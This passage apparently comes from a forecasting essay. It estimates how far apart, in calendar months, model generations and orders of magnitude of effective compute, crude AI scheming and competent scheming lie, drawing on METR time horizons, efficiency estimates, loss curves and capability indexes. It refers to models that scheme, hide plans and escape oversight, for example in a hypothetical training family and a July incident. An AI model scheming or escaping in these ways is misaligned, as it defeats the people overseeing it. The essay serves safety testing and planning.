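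The easiest rule for an outsider to apply is to require a set gain on one measure. For example, the estimator might count a public model as a new generation when its time horizon is at least double that of the last model counted. The estimator should choose the measure before looking at the results, because the choice can decide whether a model counts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same score on its general index as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Astra was not a new generation by the general index, but a team worried about agents breaking out of containment would have had good reason to count it as one.

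Counting by version number doesn't work. The table compares successive releases by time horizon. The figures come from METR's original task suite, except those for Opus 4.6, where both horizons are Cotra's round numbers.

| From | To | Earlier horizon | Later horizon | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 minutes | 75 minutes | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 minutes | 114 minutes | 1.3 |
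| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 minutes | 289 minutes | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 5 hours | about 12 hours | 2.4 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 138 minutes | 173 minutes | 1.3 |

Anthropic's move to a new whole number with Sonnet 4 brought a smaller gain than its move from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was only about one and a half times that for o3. The individual figures are uncertain (the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours), but only an unusual pattern of errors would make these steps equal.

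Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, said in October 2026 that the number in a model's name reflects the order of release, the relationship to other releases and the size of the improvement. The names Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra indicate the model's size, from smallest to largest. GPT-6.1 Terra therefore has a higher number than GPT-6 Astra, but Sanders described it as a bit worse at most things.

### One chance to test, find a fault and retrain

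If people outside the laboratory find a fault in a public model and report it in time, the developer can train the next model differently. An interval of four generations therefore offers about four chances to find and fix a fault, whether it lasts one year or five.

The size of each step also matters. Ten releases that each improve on the last by 10% produce the same total gain as one release that is 2.6 times as capable. People can catch a fault while it is still minor if the gain comes in ten small steps, but the fault may first appear at full strength if it comes all at once. In September 2026 a member of OpenAI's agent security team wrote that the "jump and suddenness" of its models' abilities in hacking and in working as swarms had surprised the company. They added that a security culture takes time to develop and that the jumps had come too fast for one to form.

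A chance counts only if the testing finishes before the next model's training is too far along to change. METR says measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, which covers setting up access, about 1,000 runs, and human review of runs where the model may have cheated. Finding out why a model misbehaved takes much longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September 2026, seven or eight weeks after AISI discovered the July incident but about a month before Järviniemi and colleagues published their investigation. If Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 differently because of the incident, it must have relied on what it knew before the findings were published.

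Developers can therefore get more chances than outsiders. A developer can test and retrain several times before a release, whereas outsiders usually get one attempt per release. An estimator should say whose chances they are counting.

### Where the count goes wrong

Small, frequent releases can inflate a count of generations. By Willison's record, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra within about two months in the autumn of 2026. Counting every release gives five generations in a period too short to complete an investigation as long as the one into the July incident. METR has skipped some releases and lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon.

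Requiring a doubling removes most of this inflation, but it can also hide real chances to learn. Suppose developer A releases a model every four months, each 40% better than the last, while developer B releases one a year that is 2.7 times as good. After a year both have made the same progress and gone through one generation under the doubling rule, but outsiders have seen three of A's models and only one of B's. The simplest solution is to report both how many steps of a set size the field has taken and how many models somebody has had time to test properly.

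Rival companies' releases also overlap. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about an hour before GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out. Someone tracking the frontier might count the three releases as one step or none, but a testing team had three new systems to test, any of which might scheme in its own way.

Unreleased models cause the opposite error. Suppose a laboratory releases one model, trains two better ones for its own use, and then releases a fourth. The public sees one large step instead of three ordinary ones. If one of the two unreleased models was the first to scheme competently, the interval ended before the public count registers it.

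Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with the Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding METR's data on internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

An internal model is not always a hidden generation, though. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the internal models in METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and takes each pair to be two versions built on the same pretraining. The gap within each pair is about three weeks of progress. dprkay also finds that an unusually large jump by Anthropic at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.

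Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But the redactions mean that anyone working from public sources has to treat the generation count as a minimum.

Staff may use a model for weeks before anyone outside can. OpenAI's spending on AI agents for its median researcher rose from about $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the increase began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. If so, OpenAI was a generation ahead of the public for about five weeks. A release date can also be ambiguous. OpenAI gave Astra to some organizations first and to ordinary subscribers over the following days.

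### The running example in both units

The running example goes from December 2024 to July 2026. Because both dates are known only to the month, it lasts between 18 and 20 months, or about 19.

Other reasonable choices change this figure by much more. December 2024 is only the latest possible date for the near end, because Apollo's suite was its first and there is no earlier clean run to compare it with. Dating the near end by the release of the models Apollo tested would lengthen the period to as much as 28 months, since Claude 3 Opus, one of the models that schemed, came out in March 2024. Dating the far end by the January 2026 incident that Anthropic found in its old transcripts would shorten the period to 13 months, although that case may not have been scheming at all. The calendar estimate is therefore 19 months, with a range of 13 to 28 depending on the dating rule.

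The number of generations depends even more on the rule.

| Rule | Generations from December 2024 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| New whole version number | Two for Anthropic (Claude 4 and Mythos 5), one for OpenAI (GPT-5) |
| Any new version number or model name | At least eight for Anthropic, at least seven for OpenAI |
| Time horizon at least double that of the last model counted, any developer | Three to six |

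The doubling rule, which counts a step each time the horizon at least doubles, is the best of these. On METR's newer task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 reached 121 minutes, just enough for the first step. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes, less than double o3's horizon, so the second step came with Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 made the third, at about 12 hours.

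Three further steps are possible. METR's tasks can't show whether Claude Mythos Preview doubled the horizon again, but it was so far ahead of Anthropic's Opus models on other measures that it probably did. Mythos 5, the model in the July incident, may have been another step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have been a step beyond the models of December 2024. The total is most likely four or five.

The count of three measured steps stays the same under some changes to the method. On METR's older suite, o3 doesn't quite qualify, so the first step comes in August 2025, with Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. Opus 4.5 is still the second. Lowering the required gain from two times to 1.5 times gives three or four steps, because Opus 4.5 is almost exactly at that threshold. Raising it to three times gives only two steps.

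Four or five generations in 19 months is one every four to five months. A twelve-week investigation fits between generations and leaves the developer one or two months to act on the findings. If generations come twice as fast, the next one will arrive before the investigation ends.

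## Counting in orders of magnitude of effective compute

Calendar time and public generations both depend on how fast developers work and what they release. Effective compute avoids this by measuring how much more training one system needs than another. An estimator can say, for example, that competent scheming takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute than crude scheming, without estimating how long developers will take to get there.

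### Definition and a worked example

Effective compute is the product of two numbers:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency factor

Physical training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, usually called floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer uses to train a model. The efficiency factor is the number of operations that methods from a base year would need to do the work of one operation with newer methods, so it is 1 in the base year.

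Suppose a developer trained a model in the base year with 10²⁵ operations. It now trains another with 10²⁶, using methods that are six times as efficient. The new model has ten times the physical compute and 60 times the effective compute. The base-10 logarithm of 60 is 1.78, so the new model is 1.78 OOMs beyond the old one. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, this distance splits into 1 OOM from the larger training run and 0.78 from better methods. On the same scale, a doubling is 0.3 OOMs and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

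Better filtering of the training text counts as a gain in efficiency if it lets a developer reach the same result with less computation, while training longer on more text of the same quality counts as more physical compute.

### Stating a gap in OOMs

The practice of stating the gap between two levels of capability in OOMs comes from research on how suddenly AI might transform the economy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He called this the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was four OOMs, and he thought anything from about one to eight was plausible.

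Davidson first set an upper limit. He guessed that AI able to do all the tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods, and that a model using about 10²⁷, 300 times as many as the largest model of the time, would still not manage 20% of the tasks. The gap therefore had to be less than nine OOMs. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five OOMs. He got a lower estimate, about two OOMs, from human brains. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, and he extrapolated, in what he admitted was a heroic stretch, that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points. He thought that would be enough to cross the gap, and that a comparable increase in model size would take about 100 times the training compute.

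Davidson set the distance first, then separately modeled how long it would take to cover. Four orders of magnitude took about eight years in a simple version of his model and about five in a fuller version where AI helped with the research.

An estimator who applies this approach to scheming has to replace both milestones, and Davidson's four OOMs do not carry over. He said the framework can't predict when AI will be superhuman at deception, though he thought this plausibly correlates with things it can predict. The most direct evidence on the size of a scheming gap would come from a family of models that one developer trained with the same methods at different sizes.

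Suppose a developer trains a family of models and gives each one the same goal, tasks and oversight. The model trained with 10²³ operations doesn't scheme. The models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ scheme and usually get caught, and the one trained with 10²⁶ escapes in more than half of its attempts. Crude scheming then starts somewhere between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations and competent scheming between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the gap is between one and three orders of magnitude. Training models at sizes in between would narrow that range.

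### Estimating the efficiency factor

A developer can look up how many operations it used but has to estimate efficiency. The standard way is to compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same result.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, which relates compute to performance, the company finds that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Physical compute also tripled, so effective compute rose tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

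Outsiders don't have the companies' scaling curves, so they have to infer them from public results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this by first combining 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute in a simple way:

C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of training operations, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises, a model can reach the same score with less compute.

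The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Each OOM adds about 0.39 to the score on average. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so they are about 2.7 OOMs apart.

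The weak point is k, which is based on only four models in each of three families. Taken separately, the families give efficiency gains of four times a year (LLaMA 2), five times (the original LLaMA) and 20 times (LLaMA 3.1). With statistical error included, the range runs from one (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also repeated the calculation for the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their overall scores, and got about nine times a year. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but quoting it without the range implies far more precision than the data support.

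Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a direct experiment instead. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of these using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, six years of improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and improvements in model design and training technique over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient.

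The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of roughly 44 times, or 1.6 OOMs. That is only about 1.9 times a year over six years. At six times a year, the total would have been about 47,000 times, or 4.7 OOMs.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the studies measuring different things. Patel and Han used tiny models, trained with seven OOMs less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations, and looked only at pretraining and published methods. Ho and colleagues' figure covers finished frontier models, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning and from methods that companies keep secret.

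Patel and Han also give reasons to expect different results at larger scale. They think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show. Careful data filtering may matter less for a large model, which has room to absorb mediocre text. At frontier scale, the gain from model design would therefore probably be more than 3.7 times and the gain from data less than 12.0 times. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is the better starting point for an interval between two frontier models, because it comes from models much closer to them in size.

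### How much physical compute developers use

Training compute, the other half of the formula, should be easier to measure, but companies usually keep it secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less.

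This surprised people who estimate training compute. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He then reworked the estimate assuming the true number was a quarter of that. A fourfold error is 0.6 OOMs, or about nine months of efficiency gains at the sixfold annual rate.

Compute is hard to estimate partly because the work in each operation depends on the precision of the numbers. Nesov's original guess assumed 8-bit arithmetic, and he now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. An estimator comparing two models should check that both counts use the same precision.

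The effect of such an error depends on where the efficiency factor comes from. If an estimator gets the new model's effective compute from its performance, as in Davidson's example, overestimating its physical compute lowers the estimated efficiency gain by the same factor, and the total is unaffected. But if the efficiency factor comes from elsewhere, such as a general rate of sixfold a year, the total is too high by the same factor as the physical compute. The sixfold rate would itself be too low if Ho and colleagues used compute figures that were too high for recent models.

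IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that better algorithms account for much of the recent gain in capability. He also said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below any fixed threshold in physical compute. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations one year would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next.

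Anthropic has also proposed letting the public see how laboratories allocate their compute. That would help with only half of the effective compute calculation, because outsiders would still need to know how efficiently each laboratory trains its models.

### What the unit does well

The main appeal of effective compute is that it separates the size of the interval from the speed of progress. If AI systems take over more of the research and double the rate of progress, a forecast of two years becomes wrong, but a forecast of two orders of magnitude can stay the same.

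Unlike a count of model generations, effective compute covers internal models as easily as public ones. Developers can also predict it before a training run, because they choose the run's size in advance and can estimate their efficiency from smaller experiments. A laboratory could therefore plan to test for scheming at every half OOM, including partway through a long training run.

### Efficiency depends on scale and task

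A single efficiency factor is accurate only if a new method helps equally at every scale of training, and many methods don't. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The method therefore adds 0.04 OOMs of effective compute at the smaller scale and 0.6 at the larger.

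This can change the measured distance between two models. In the earlier example, the company found a gain of about 3.3 by comparing its methods at the performance of the larger 2026 model. Davidson suggests a second calculation, in which the company uses its 2026 methods to train a model on 10²⁵ operations, the same number as in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain is only 2.5. The total distance is then 7.5 times, or 0.88 OOMs, compared with 1 OOM in the first calculation.

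Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. The distortion is largest in long comparisons, such as when an outsider compares one model from the start of the interval with another from the end. Over a long enough period, the old methods may not be able to match the new model with any amount of compute, and then the efficiency factor has no meaningful value. The best remedy is to divide the interval into short steps, estimate the gain in each, and multiply the results.

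Efficiency also varies by task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. A method that halves the compute needed for good code might not improve a model's ability to mislead people. Scheming probably depends on a mixture of planning, coding and judging what an overseer can see, and overall scores may measure efficiency at that mixture poorly.

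### Reinforcement learning and inference

Effective compute worked best as a measure when pretraining accounted for nearly all of a model's training. Reinforcement learning complicates it because an operation used in learning to solve problems doesn't have the same effect as one used in learning to predict text. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same pretraining loss although o1 is clearly more capable. Counting only pretraining would put the two models at nearly the same point on the scale, but adding up all the operations would still require knowing how much each kind contributes to capability.

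Reinforcement learning may affect a model's inclination to scheme as well as its skill. According to the same article, Kaplan thinks it is more likely than pretraining to make a model depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Two models with the same effective compute could therefore behave quite differently if one learned from badly designed tasks.

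Distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) causes a similar problem. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, but its compute count doesn't include the compute used on the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate for this reason. An estimate of the interval can't simply exclude them, because a distilled model might be the first to scheme competently.

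The formula excludes inference compute, which a model uses when it runs and which also affects what it can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. The same model might therefore scheme crudely on a small inference budget and competently on a large one, with no change in its effective compute. An estimate in OOMs should use the same inference budget at both ends of the interval and state what it is.

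### Equal steps, unequal skill at deception

Even a perfect count of OOMs would not measure how much better at scheming a model gets with each one. Hiding something usually takes several steps, and one mistake can expose the whole plan. Suppose a scheme has five steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 70% with one OOM and from 70% to 90% with the next. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. The second OOM adds three times as much as the first and takes the model past the 50% mark for competence, although the chance of getting each step right rose by 20 percentage points both times.

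A model can also be better at some schemes than others, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's mixed results at sabotage showed, so the same level of effective compute can be enough for one scheme and too little for another.

A gap in orders of magnitude of effective compute is most useful when somebody has measured scheming at several points along it. Without those measurements, an estimator who says that models are "halfway" to competent scheming because they have crossed one of two orders of magnitude is assuming that scheming ability improves equally with each one, and there is no good reason to expect that.

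### The running example in OOMs

The running example lasts 19 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, efficiency alone rises over that period by a factor of 6^(19/12), which is about 17, or 1.2 OOMs. The result is quite different if the assumed rate changes.

| Source of the efficiency rate | Gain per year | OOMs over 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 0.4 |
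| Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 2 slope | 4 times | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, average slope | 6 times | 1.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 times | 1.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 slope | 20 times | 2.1 |

The sixfold rate comes from models released before 2026. If efficiency gains sped up in the first half of that year along with other measures of progress, 1.2 is probably a little low.

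Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the largest training runs grew at the same rate, they would be about 6.6 times as large after 19 months, a gain of 0.8 OOMs in physical compute. This is a high estimate, because a developer needn't use all of the largest data center for one run, and McCandlish's remarks suggest that Anthropic has relied less on larger runs than outsiders assumed.

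*My picture of the present in AI* also gives a lower figure. It suggests that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest. If 1.2 OOMs of algorithmic progress is 80% of the total, the total is 1.5 OOMs and the remainder is 0.3. If it is 60%, the total is 2.0 and the remainder is 0.8. Some of the remainder comes from spending on data, so the part from physical compute could be slightly smaller.

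The running example therefore covers about 1.5 to 2 OOMs of effective compute, an increase of roughly 30 to 100 times. That range allows only for uncertainty about physical compute. The interval lasts anywhere from 13 to 28 months depending on where its two ends are placed, so the efficiency part alone could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 OOMs.

This count also has a basic flaw. It multiplies a yearly rate by a number of months, which restates the calendar estimate in another unit, so it doesn't yet separate distance from speed. An independent count would need the physical compute and efficiency of the models at each end, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Apollo's tests and Mythos 5 in the July incident. Kaplan's statement doesn't settle the question for Mythos 5, because it covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and Nesov thinks the Mythos models may be among the exceptions. Anthropic trained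 both models, so it could do the calculation from its own records.

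## Checking the compute scale against loss and capability scores

We could check the estimate of 1.5 to 2 OOMs for the running example against pretraining loss, which describes a base model before reinforcement learning, or against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which describes the finished model. The two measures give quite different results for 2026.

### How developers measure loss

To measure loss, a developer gives a base model text that it did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

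L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so people also call loss log-perplexity. In this case the perplexity is 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text takes few bits to record when the model gave it a high probability. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence from training such a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence.

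According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

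Equal falls in loss do not represent equal progress, because each takes more compute than the last. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss approaches a floor that no model can beat. In the usual scaling laws, each OOM of compute removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to that floor. If the distance is 0.50 and each OOM removes 10% of what remains, the first OOM lowers the loss by 0.050, the second by 0.045 and the third by 0.041. The link from loss to capability is also unclear in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exchange in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

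Comparing models by loss per token can also mislead if they use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 225 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If they don't, they could understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and so overstate the later acceleration.

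Loss also depends on training data. Patel and Han refused to compare their small models by loss because they had trained the models on different datasets. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, so a newer model could score better partly because it trained on more code.

### How Epoch AI computes the ECI

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the version it used for a similar index of mathematics. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

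σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula means finding the values that best reproduce the observed results. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link the tests.

Epoch AI fixes the arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130.

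The ECI's steps are equal only in a statistical sense. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 succeed 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, so the first one-unit gain in ability adds 23 percentage points and the third adds seven. dprkay suggests that such indexes may also tend to rise in a straight line because people design benchmarks in response to models and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. If so, steady growth in the ECI is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears.

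### GPT-4o and o3

Capability scores can rise substantially with hardly any change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A table from Epoch AI gives slightly different scores, 128.8 and 147.1, perhaps because the index changes as new results come in. The gain was therefore 18 to 22 points in 11 months, depending on which scores are used.

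An estimator can convert ECI scores to effective compute using Ho and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 2.7 OOMs apart. The two models' ECI scores differ by 23.8 points, so one OOM corresponds to about nine points. By that conversion, o3 is more than two OOMs ahead of GPT-4o, though the two are at almost the same level when measured by loss.

The same thing happened again later. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7.

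In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, the ECI rose over time 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov calculated loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. It may not apply to the leading closed models, but it suggests that loss misses about half of the progress that the ECI records.

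### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain used 13 base models since GPT-3.5 to estimate OpenAI's rate at 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it. The newer rate is about seven times the older one, although Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

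The decline behind the older rate was uneven. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.09 in four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for 0.08. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. OpenAI's pretraining therefore improved sharply, then, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, stayed roughly level for years before improving sharply again.

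In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks delayed work explains the second improvement. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed pretraining, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for a few overlapping training runs of three to four months each. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

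AI assistance is the more consequential explanation, because better AI could speed up the research that improves AI. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to below half. The timing of the change in OpenAI's loss fits this explanation poorly. dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later training, so a change in February 2026 would largely reflect research from 2025, when AI agents were weaker. Pachocki also says that an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could come in 2027 or later, which suggests he doesn't think it has happened yet.

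OpenAI may also have begun a new round of scaling, with much larger training runs. Larger runs would lower loss even if OpenAI's methods had not changed. GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year earlier. According to dprkay, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This does not rule out the same cause at OpenAI.

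Measurement error is also possible. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the change.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, is a partial test of gw's explanation. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that it was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their levels aren't directly comparable. Still, gw's explanation fits the contrast in trends well, since a company with no backlog should have had less catching up to do. It doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up at all, so some of the change probably has a cause that the companies share.

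Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. OpenAI's next stated loss window, 0.68 to 0.70, is 0.06 to 0.08 below the model that did the mathematics. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get there in about five to six months. If 2026 was mostly catching up, the average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide. Loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in autumn 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, reaching the window would take about a year and a half to two years. If gw is right, the curve should flatten again in 2027, whereas AI assistance should keep it steep.

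### Why the capability indexes show no break

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI) at the point when OpenAI's base models may have begun improving seven times as fast. In a note of December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis to explain this. The note is an early update that had less review than METR's usual reports.

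They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A model that uses a long chain of thought well can do much better on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. The ECI and MCI allow flexible use of this text, but loss does not depend on it. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their strength came from the base model and how much from the chain of thought.

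For example, suppose the ECI rises by 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better base models contribute two points and better use of output contributes 12. In 2026, better base models contribute nine and better use of output contributes five. Loss would then fall much faster in 2026, even though the ECI rises by the same amount in both years.

The explanation works only if one source slows down by about as much as the other speeds up. That would be a surprising coincidence, unless OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reasoning back to pretraining. A simpler possibility is that the ECI is too imprecise to show a recent change. Its best score rose 6.3 points, from 156.2 in early February 2026 to 162.5 in early June, or about 18 points a year. If the earlier rate of 14 points a year had doubled, the rise would have been 9.5 points. Each score has a 90% interval of about three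 points in either direction, so four months of data can't clearly distinguish the two rises.

### One acceleration or two

The evidence for an earlier acceleration, in 2024, is stronger. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this pattern on four measures: the ECI, its mathematics index, METR's time horizon, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the analysis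 shows that progress sped up, but not whether it is still speeding up.

Progress on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at this kind of task, though there was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training is easier. The acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

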